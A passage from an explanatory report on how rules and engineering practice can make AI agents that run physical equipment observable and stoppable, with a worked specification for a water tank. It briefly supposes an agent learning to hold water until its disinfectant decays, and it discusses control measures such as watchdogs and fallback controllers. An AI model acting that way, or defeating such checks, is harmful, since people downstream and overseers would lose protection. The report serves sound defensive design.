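The California DMV's rules also require a company that tests driverless vehicles to continuously monitor each vehicle and its communications link, using a redundant network. The company must describe what the vehicle can do if the link degrades or fails. Remote assistants must be able to immobilise a vehicle. The company must explain how it decides the number of assistants available, but the rules set no ratio of staff to vehicles. The requirements for remote assistants also apply to vehicles in commercial deployment.

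The rules are much more specific about emergencies. Since 1 July 2026, companies applying to test driverless vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) have had to certify that someone with situational awareness of the vehicle will answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. They must also order their fleets to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's request. The two-minute limit applies only to sending the order, so a car stuck in traffic could take far longer to leave. These limits would have helped during the San Francisco blackout, when city dispatchers spent long periods on hold.

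Test vehicles must also store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, in a form that nobody can overwrite, and the company must keep it for three years. This minimum has a serious gap because it doesn't cover what happens after the collision. A recording of the Cruise crash could have met it and still ended before the car dragged the pedestrian. The DMV may ask for more information, but it can't obtain data that the vehicle never stored.

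Companies must report vehicle immobilisations every month, including how long each one lasted and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. The definition covers stops in a traffic lane that require someone to retrieve or drive the vehicle. It seems to leave out cars that wait a long time for remote advice and then continue by themselves, as most of the stopped Waymos did in the blackout. The reports could therefore miss an early sign that a company has too few remote staff.

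If a company breaks the rules, the California DMV can refuse or suspend its testing permit. It can also impose narrower restrictions, such as a smaller fleet, shorter hours or a human driver in the car. A suspension normally requires 15 days' notice but can take effect immediately if there is an imminent hazard.

### Voluntary guidance for plants and ships

Nine agencies from seven countries published the guidance on AI in operational technology in December 2025. It covers machine learning, language models and AI agents. The agencies "encourage" operators of critical infrastructure to follow it but do not require them to.

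The guidance from CISA and its partners recommends logging, known safe thresholds, points where people can intervene, and a fallback to control without AI. At the tank, the operator could log each reading and command, set a maximum level, and require a person's approval to exceed it. If the agent failed, a conventional controller could take over the pump. The operator would still have to decide how often to measure the level and how much error to accept.

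Falling back to manual control also requires operators who can still run the equipment. The agencies warn that operators can lose those skills by relying too much on AI, and that they may miss safety-critical information if the AI misses it too. They also warn that false alarms from AI can distract operators and lead to further mistakes. A plant that adopts the guidance should therefore practise running without the AI, ideally with some of the usual readings unavailable.

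In the guidance's examples, AI agents and language models are used mainly at the business level, such as for improving workflows, while predictive models are used at the equipment level. Yokogawa's agents at the Fadhili gas plant already control equipment directly, so some operators will need more detailed advice than these examples offer.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, is developing a code for autonomous ships. Its June 2025 timetable scheduled a non-mandatory code for adoption in May 2026. A mandatory version is due for adoption by July 2030 and would enter into force in January 2032. Until then, the code itself doesn't bind shipowners, although a country can set its own conditions for ships under its flag.

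An IMO working group agreed in 2023 that every autonomous ship should have a human master, who may be ashore, and that the master should have the means to intervene when necessary. A master ashore needs some view of the ship to intervene, but the principle doesn't specify what that view must include or how old its data may be.

### The requirements compared

| Rule or guidance | Status | What must be visible or recorded | How quickly | Proof | What follows if it is missing |
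|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU supervisory function, section 3.2.4 | Binding from 20 January 2027 | Operation, movement and safe positioning, with alerts | No figure | Manufacturer's risk and conformity assessments | Machine must not operate if the function is inactive |
| EU remote control, section 3.3.3 | Binding from 20 January 2027 | Validation signal received by the machine | "Specified time", no figure | Manufacturer's risk and conformity assessments | Machine stops immediately |
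| EU safety records, section 1.2.1 | Binding from 20 January 2027 | Interventions and safety software versions for 5 years; some safety decisions for 1 year | On an authority's request, no deadline in this section | The records | Authorities can order correction, withdrawal or recall |
| California remote assistance | Binding | Data that helps assistants understand the situation | No limit, but average and maximum latency stated | Safety case describing tests at those latencies | DMV can refuse, restrict or suspend a permit |
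| California emergency contact, lighter test vehicles | Binding since 1 July 2026 | Vehicle's situation, to the staff who answer | 30 seconds to answer; 2 minutes to order vehicles out of an area | Company's certification | DMV can refuse, restrict or suspend a permit |
| Guidance by CISA and partners | Voluntary | Logs, and whether the AI is within safe thresholds | Left to the operator | Testing recommended | No penalty |
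| IMO principles on remote operation | Voluntary; mandatory code planned for 2032 | Enough for a master to intervene | No figure | None specified | No penalty |

### Should the law set fixed numbers?

Numerical limits are easier to check than a requirement that a view be "complete and accurate", which two experts could interpret differently. For example, a dispatcher can time how long a company takes to answer a call. A fixed number also prevents a manufacturer from choosing a limit to suit its existing equipment. Without one, a company with a poor radio might specify a ten-second wait for the validation signal, and an inspector would have to prove that this was too long.

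The main argument against a single time limit is that machines differ so much. A one-second limit would be needlessly expensive for the tank, which takes 20 minutes to overflow, and too slow for a steering fault on a motorway.

Companies can also meet a numerical requirement without achieving its purpose. A gauge that reports every second but reads 20 cm low would satisfy a rule about how often it reports. A company could answer an emergency call within 30 seconds and then put the caller on hold. California requires 50,000 miles of testing with a human driver before most companies can apply to test without one. This threshold rules out very poor systems but provides little evidence about rare faults. Even if those miles included no dangerous failure, the true rate of such failures could be as high as one in about 17,000 miles, at 95 percent confidence.

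The EU does set numbers for hazards that engineers understand well. Under Annex III, a lifting chain must "as a general rule" be able to hold four times its maximum working load. A single number works here because chains behave similarly wherever people use them. Telemetry would need different defaults for different types of machine, and it is better to put those in technical standards than in legislation because standards are easier to revise. EU law already presumes that a machine built to an official harmonised standard meets the legal requirements that standard covers. But harmonised standards on AI under the Machinery Regulation are not yet available, according to EUROGIP.

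Until such standards exist, the law could require each manufacturer to set its own limit on delay based on how fast the hazard develops, test the machine at that limit, and make it respond safely when the limit is exceeded. California covers part of this by requiring companies to state their latencies and describe their tests. The EU covers another part by requiring the machine to stop when the validation signal is late. Combining the two would give inspectors a limit to check for each machine, without setting the same limit for a car and a water tank.

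This approach works only if the regulator has the expertise to challenge a weak calculation. The DMV may consult outside experts when it reviews a safety case. The public has less chance to check the calculation, because companies can ask to keep confidential business information out of the version the DMV may release, and they might treat their latency figures as confidential.

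## How can minimum observability requirements be set before deployment?

A minimum observability requirement specifies what a site must measure, how often, how accurately and by what independent means before an AI agent may operate there. Where the law sets no figures for these, someone has to calculate them for each machine. The procedure below combines control theory, functional safety practice and lessons from accidents. It is not an existing standard, and nobody has tried the whole procedure on a real site.

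The closest precedent covers a single hazard, the overfilling of fuel tanks. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance written after the Buncefield explosion, sets a tank's alarm levels far enough apart to leave time to detect, diagnose and stop an unwanted rise. The calculation assumes the worst combination of filling rate and travel time to the valve. The preferred safeguard is an automatic cut-off that is physically and electrically separate from the gauge. The site must also be able to stop a transfer even when it can't communicate with a remote location. The procedure applies the same reasoning to other hazards and to the agent itself.

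### Eight steps for each hazard

1. **Name the state that must be known.** For an overflow, this is the water level.
2. **Test whether the sensors reveal it.** The rank test does this for a simplified model. The engineer should also work out what each sensor would show if it were stuck, biased or out of range.
3. **Set the accuracy and reading interval.** Subtract the time needed to respond from the process safety time, then fit the readings into what remains.
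4. **Require an independent check.** It should share no instrument, power supply or link with the agent.
5. **Limit missed hazards and false alarms.** The first limit depends on how much harm is acceptable, and the second on how many alarms the staff can investigate.
6. **Fix the longest permitted silence and the fallback.**
7. **Tie the agent's authority to the quality of the telemetry.**
8. **Test the result.** Remove sensors, delay messages and inject faults, then repeat the tests after any relevant change.

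If no affordable sensor can reveal the machine's state in time, the designer can change the machine. For example, a pump with half the flow rate would double the time before a tank overflows. Without such a change, the agent should not control that hazard unless the people who could be harmed knowingly accept the risk.

### A specification for the water tank

Suppose the remote water tank's rim is at 4 metres. The agent normally keeps the water between 2 and 3 metres and is not allowed to fill the tank above 3.3 metres. An overflow would flood an occupied building, and the company accepts one in 500 years.

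At full inflow, an overflow occurs 20 minutes after the level reaches the alarm threshold of 3.4 metres. The operator, radio and pump take up 13 of those minutes, and allowing for a gauge error of 3 cm takes up another, which leaves six. The alarm requires two high readings and must still work if one reading is lost, so three reporting intervals have to fit into those six minutes, and the gauge must report at least every two minutes.

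A gauge's bias can't be detected from its own readings alone, so the tank needs a second gauge. If both are rated accurate to within 3 cm, a difference of more than 6 cm means at least one is faulty. A float switch at 2.5 metres helps identify which, because the water passes it on nearly every filling.

The independent check is another float switch, 10 cm below the rim, that cuts the pump's power directly. At one overfilling every five years, the cut-off may fail at most once in every 100 times it is needed. With yearly testing, its failure probability is 0.012 including the relay and wiring, which just misses that target. Testing every six months halves the switch's share and lowers the total to about 0.0074, or one overflow in roughly 680 years. The test must raise the water to the switch. If it missed more than about 3 percent of hidden faults over ten years, the cut-off would again fall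 short of its target.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Hazard and target | Overflow no more than once in 500 years |
| Level gauges | Two of different types, with separate power supplies, each accurate to 3 cm |
| Gauge check | Float switch at 2.5 m, compared with both gauges at every filling |
| Pump check | Motor-current sensor, to show whether the pump obeyed |
| Reading interval | 2 minutes, with the time of measurement attached |
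| Alarm | 3.4 m, after two high readings from either gauge |
| Local cut-off | Float switch at 3.9 m, wired to the pump's power; its self-test stops the pump if it finds a fault |
| Missed hazards | Cut-off fails at most 1 time in 100; alarm misses at most 1 in 10 |
| False alarms | At most one a week |
| Longest silence | 5 minutes, then a local controller takes over |
| Test interval | 6 months, by raising the water to the cut-off switch |
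| Records | Readings, requests and commands, on a recorder the agent can't alter |

The target doesn't count on the alarm, because a bad gauge could both cause the overfilling and stop the alarm from sounding. The false-alarm limit is based on staff time. At that limit, a company with 1,000 such tanks would receive about 143 false alarms a day, which would take seven hours to handle at three minutes each. To stay within the limit, no more than about one reading in 5,000 could cause a false alarm, a fifth of the rate Blakely used to compare detectors.

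The control room sends the tank a signal every minute. After five missed signals, a simple local controller takes over and runs the pump only when the water is below the 2.5-metre switch, with at least ten minutes between starts. Stopping the pump completely would prevent an overflow but could leave customers without water. Running dry is a separate hazard that needs its own target, low-level alarm and tests.

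### Reducing authority as telemetry worsens

The agent doesn't have to lose all its authority at the first missed signal.

| Authority | What the agent may do | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Act freely | Fill to 3.3 m | All requirements met |
| Act within tighter limits | Fill to 3 m | Third missed signal in a row, or no reading from one gauge for 6 minutes |
| Propose only | Suggest pump starts for a person to approve | Gauges differ by more than 6 cm, either differs from the float switch by more than 4 cm, or the cut-off has acted |
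| Stop | Nothing | Fifth missed signal in a row, no reading from either gauge for 6 minutes, or a fault in the cut-off |

When the agent has to stop, the local controller normally runs the pump. If the cut-off is faulty, the pump must stay off until someone repairs the cut-off or stands beside the tank.

Lowering the limit by 30 cm allows for a gauge bias of 20 cm and three minutes of filling at full inflow. With the random signal losses in the watchdog example, the limit would fall more than once a day. Lowering it for a few minutes does little harm, but stopping the agent that often would be disruptive, so the agent is stopped only at the fifth missed signal.

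When the link is dead, the "propose only" level is skipped because nobody would receive the proposals. Because the link can fail, a device at the tank has to enforce the limits, and the agent must not be able to change them.

The agent's authority should return more slowly than it is withdrawn, so that a weak connection doesn't switch the limits back and forth. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends resuming only after the problem has been resolved and the machine's authority renewed. At the tank, the agent could regain its full limit after 30 minutes without three missed signals in a row. After a gauge disagreement or a cut-off, a person should find the cause before the limit is restored.

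The oil industry already requires wider margins where measurement is poorer. API 2350, the American Petroleum Institute's standard on preventing overfills, sets default response times for petroleum tanks whose owners haven't calculated their own. The industry site Inspenet lists them as 60 minutes for category 0 and 45, 30 and 15 minutes for categories 1, 2 and 3. Category 0 is for tanks that staff gauge only by hand, according to PROCESS Worldwide's *Reducing the risk of overfills*. At the water tank's filling rate, a 60-minute response time would require 1.8 metres of empty space, and a 15-minute response time would require 45 cm. These categories depend on the equipment installed, whereas the agent's authority would also change from minute to minute with that equipment's condition.

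### Fault-injection tests

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests injecting faults such as sensor bias, wrong timestamps, processing delays, network loss, low power and worn actuators. The testers should record whether the system detects each fault, contains it and chooses the right fallback. They could begin with these faults at the tank, with a person ready to shut off the inflow by hand.

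| Injected fault | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|
| Disconnect one gauge | Limit falls to 3 m within 6 minutes |
| Freeze one gauge during filling | Agent can only propose before the water rises another 12 cm |
| Make both gauges read 20 cm low | Float switch at 2.5 m exposes the error at the next filling |
| Delay every signal by 4 minutes | Tank counts late signals as missed |
| Block the radio | Limit falls after the third missed signal; local controller takes over after the fifth |
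| Hold the agent's pump relay closed | Cut-off stops the pump through its own relay |

The delay test catches a timer that tracks only when signals arrive, which is an easy mistake to make. If every signal is four minutes late, one still arrives each minute, so the timer never runs out. The tank has to check when the control room sent each signal.

Passing every test once proves little about reliability. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the alarm misses fewer than one hazard in ten requires it to catch 29 out of 29 injected hazards. Showing that the cut-off fails less than once in 100 times would take 299 tests without a failure, so the engineer also has to rely on failure rates for its parts. The tests should cover different causes, because 29 tests with frozen gauges don't show whether the alarm would catch slow drift.

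### Autosub3: accepting a machine that nobody can watch

Some machines have to work where no supervisor can follow them. In January 2009, the National Oceanography Centre in Southampton sent Autosub3, a robot submarine, under the floating ice of the Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica. A fault that would be minor in open water could lead to the loss of the vehicle there, because it couldn't surface.

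The centre had already lost one vehicle, Autosub2, under Antarctic ice in 2005. The inquiry could not identify the cause because nobody could recover the vehicle (Strutt, 2006, *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*). It judged a loss of power and an abort command equally likely. An abort normally sends such a vehicle to the surface, which is a good fallback in open water but a very bad one under an ice shelf. The inquiry also criticised the lack of any formal procedure for assessing reliability or technical risk.

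For Autosub3, the centre's director first set an acceptable probability of losing the vehicle. The engineers then estimated the actual probability and could approve only plans that met the limit. They had too few missions under ice to estimate it by counting losses, so they combined the vehicle's fault history with expert judgement. *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments* (Brito, Griffiths and Challenor, 2010) describes how eight outside experts considered 63 past faults and incidents and estimated the chance that each would have led to the loss of the vehicle in a given environment, such as open water or under an ice shelf.

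In *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, Brito and Griffiths report that the experts' average estimates for a fault under an ice shelf ranged from 7 to 39 percent. The team therefore built two models, one from the average judgements of the optimistic experts and one from those of the pessimistic experts. Each model produced a curve of the probability of survival against distance. The curve dropped at the distance of each past fault, and it dropped more for faults the experts thought were more dangerous.

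The first results were far above the director's limits. The table includes "fast ice", sea ice attached to the shore or the glacier.

| Planned missions | Acceptable risk of loss | First estimate, optimistic to pessimistic | Monitored run needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum set, no fast ice | 10% | 26–56% | 28 km |
| Minimum set, with fast ice | 17% | 40–81% | 33 km |
| Full set, no sea ice | 20% | 53–86% | 43 km |
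| Full set, with fast ice | 23% | 64–96% | 48 km |

The team redesigned an actuator that had failed and removed that mission's faults from the model. It also assumed that the vehicle would complete ten short trials without a fault. The other change was to monitor the vehicle for a set distance before committing it to the ice. On one optimistic curve, the probability of survival was about 0.90 at 30 km and 0.88 at 100 km, so a vehicle that had survived the first 30 km had about a 98 percent chance (0.88 ÷ 0.90) of surviving the next 70.

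A monitored run helps only if faults tend to appear early. If the risk per kilometre were constant, a vehicle that had just completed 30 km would be no safer than one starting out, and if parts wore out, it would be less safe. An AI agent's monitored run may also include none of the conditions that the agent handles badly.

Autosub3 completed three missions under the ice as planned. On the fourth, its collision avoidance failed 55 km in and it hit the ice, but it returned to open water on its own. Three of the centre's own experts judged that this fault had a 58 percent chance of causing a loss. The team added the fault to the model, which gave a risk of loss of about 5 percent for each of two further missions and 9 percent for the two combined. The director approved both missions and they succeeded, bringing the total distance under the ice to 510 km.

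Those last estimates seem too low. Brito and Griffiths's published curve gives a 5 percent risk of loss if the 100 km journey includes the 48 km monitored run. But the plan was for about 100 km under the ice, and if that distance comes after the monitored run, the same curve gives 8 percent for each mission and about 15 percent for both. The missions' success doesn't show which figure was right, because the vehicle would usually have survived even at a 15 percent risk.

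A good record under ice doesn't guarantee survival either. The University of Gothenburg's vehicle Ran disappeared in January 2024, and nobody knows why. Its project leader, Anna Wåhlin, said more than 40 earlier missions below ice had given the team confidence (National Oceanography Centre, 2024). But 40 missions without a loss are compatible with a true risk of up to about one in 14 per mission. In the University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier*, Wåhlin called such a loss "a likely end for Ran" that the team had knowingly risked.

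These teams could accept the risk because they stood to lose mainly equipment and data. The people in a building below a water tank have not agreed to such a risk. The precedent supports setting an acceptable risk before seeing the estimate, watching a machine before leaving it alone, and revising the estimate after a near miss, but it does not justify leaving an agent unwatched where it could injure someone.

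### What recent safety proposals require

Several 2026 proposals would have developers make a structured argument that AI in robots and vehicles is safe, but they differ widely in how much detail about telemetry they require.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* is the most specific proposal. For each condition a monitor checks, it calls for specifying the assumption at stake, the signal and its update rate, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who is responsible. It also grades trust from T0, where nobody has substantiated any claim, to T5, where a claim stays justified as the system changes. The grade applies to one machine doing one job in stated conditions, and it can fall when monitoring becomes unavailable. At T3, the machine must detect that it needs help while it can still continue safely. At T4, losing a communication service must not disable local protection,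 so a tank whose only protection was a radio alarm would not qualify. The proposal leaves the numerical thresholds to industry-specific standards.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for SimLingo, a driving system that takes spoken-style commands and uses one camera in a simulator. The argument is mainly that the car will accept safe instructions and reject dangerous ones. One goal is that SimLingo process camera information properly, but the nine driving scenarios in the hazard analysis, such as changing lanes and reversing, don't include a frozen or delayed image. A car could therefore reject every dangerous instruction it understood and still act on an image that was two seconds old.

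For robot arms, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) recommends that each safety claim name the robot, gripper, sensors, workspace and types of object it covers. It also recommends that developers record where evidence is missing and when they must validate the robot again. This would stop a company from applying results from a robot with three cameras to one with a single camera, but it doesn't determine how many cameras are enough. *From bits to atoms* (2026) calls for continuous checks that a machine is still inside a verified safety envelope, and for connecting safety cases to telemetry and logs. A site with sparse telemetry would first have to show that its sensors can locate the edge of that envelope.

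*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) compares its own oversight system with six earlier approaches and rates none of the six as fully supporting audit and telemetry. The system's developers did the rating themselves, but it fits a wider pattern in which researchers have worked out much more about what an agent should be allowed to do than about what a supervisor must be able to see.

### Objections

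The procedure protects only against hazards that someone has thought of. The tank's agent might learn to store cheap water for so long that its disinfectant breaks down, which a level sensor would not detect. The original fault record for Autosub3 had a similar gap because it came from open-water missions, which included no collisions with an ice shelf. A physical cut-off helps because it works whatever caused the water to rise. Records of near misses and unexpected stops can also reveal hazards before they cause harm, but no test can prove that a list of hazards is complete.

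**Cost at old sites.** A second gauge and new wiring may cost more than the agent would save. The British fuel-storage guidance allows alternatives at existing tanks if fitting a separate automatic cut-off would create more serious risks elsewhere, but the operator must show that they reduce risk just as much. PROCESS Worldwide reports that API 2350 recognises the cost of wiring as a barrier and accepts modern wireless networks for preventing overfills. A site can also keep its old sensors and give the agent less authority. With a gauge that may read 20 cm low and reports every five minutes, the agent would have to leave the top 104 cm of the tank empty: 39 cm for the 13-minute response, 45 cm for three reading intervals and 20 cm for the gauge error. Leaving that space empty might still be cheaper than buying new equipment. If the hazard develops too quickly for any margin to help and the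 site can't afford local protection, it shouldn't use the agent.

A specification can look exact even when its inputs are guesses. Griffiths and Trembanis, who developed the Autosub method, acknowledge that turning fault records into a risk of loss has been contentious and can involve a lot of speculation. The tank's target also depends on a guess about how often the agent would overfill the tank. If it would do so once a year instead of once in five years, the expected time between overflows falls from 680 years to about 135.

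The best reply is to find out which guesses change the decision, then check them during operation. If the once-in-five-years estimate is right, the chance that the cut-off activates twice or more in a year is less than 2 percent. The company should therefore withdraw the agent and redo the calculation if the cut-off activates twice within a year. This check works for errors that show up quickly, but it can't confirm a target of one overflow in 500 years, so a company should treat that figure as a guide to design rather than a prediction.

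Each added sensor is another component that can fail. On Autosub3, acoustic telemetry was the second most common source of faults, after mechanical problems. Removing a sensor can also be dangerous. Before one mission, the team removed an upward-looking sonar, which inadvertently caused the vehicle to head off out of control. Experts put the chance of losing the vehicle after such a fault under an ice shelf at 65 to 78 percent.

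At the tank, the designer can ensure that a failed gauge only reduces the agent's authority and never disables the cut-off. If each of the two gauges fails once in five years, the site will have a gauge fault every two and a half years on average, which is reasonable to accept in order to detect bias. This argument is weaker for machines that can't safely stop or slow down. An extra sensor on an aircraft could cause more danger through false warnings than it removes, so the designer has to compare the two risks before adding it.

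A test result applies only to the version tested, so it may not hold for an agent that changes after approval. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) simulated six rounds of upgrades to a robot arm's skills. They checked whether each new version still worked with the existing software, obeyed the existing limits, behaved safely and could still be stopped or reversed. A version that passed ran in a sandbox, then in shadow mode alongside the active version, before it took control.

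Without these checks, 60 percent of activations were unsafe by the final round. With them, no activations were unsafe in any round, though the arm completed 67.4 percent of its tasks instead of 72.9 percent. Shadow running exposed 40 percent of the upgrade problems that the sandbox had missed. Returning to the old version worked in 79.8 percent of cases where behaviour drifted after activation, so the rest needed another form of protection. These results come from a simulator, and on a real machine returning to the old software wouldn't undo physical damage.

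An update to the agent can change how often the tank's cut-off is needed, though not how often the cut-off fails. The company should therefore repeat the fault-injection tests and run the new version in shadow before giving it control. If the agent retrains every night, a few hours in shadow can't reveal a mistake it would make once in five years. The company could either stop the retraining or design for an agent that overfills the tank every year. The second option would require a cut-off that fails at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which in practice means adding a second switch and relay of a different type. If no simple cut-off can detect a machine's dangers, neither shadow running nor rollback is enough to justify changing the agent every night.
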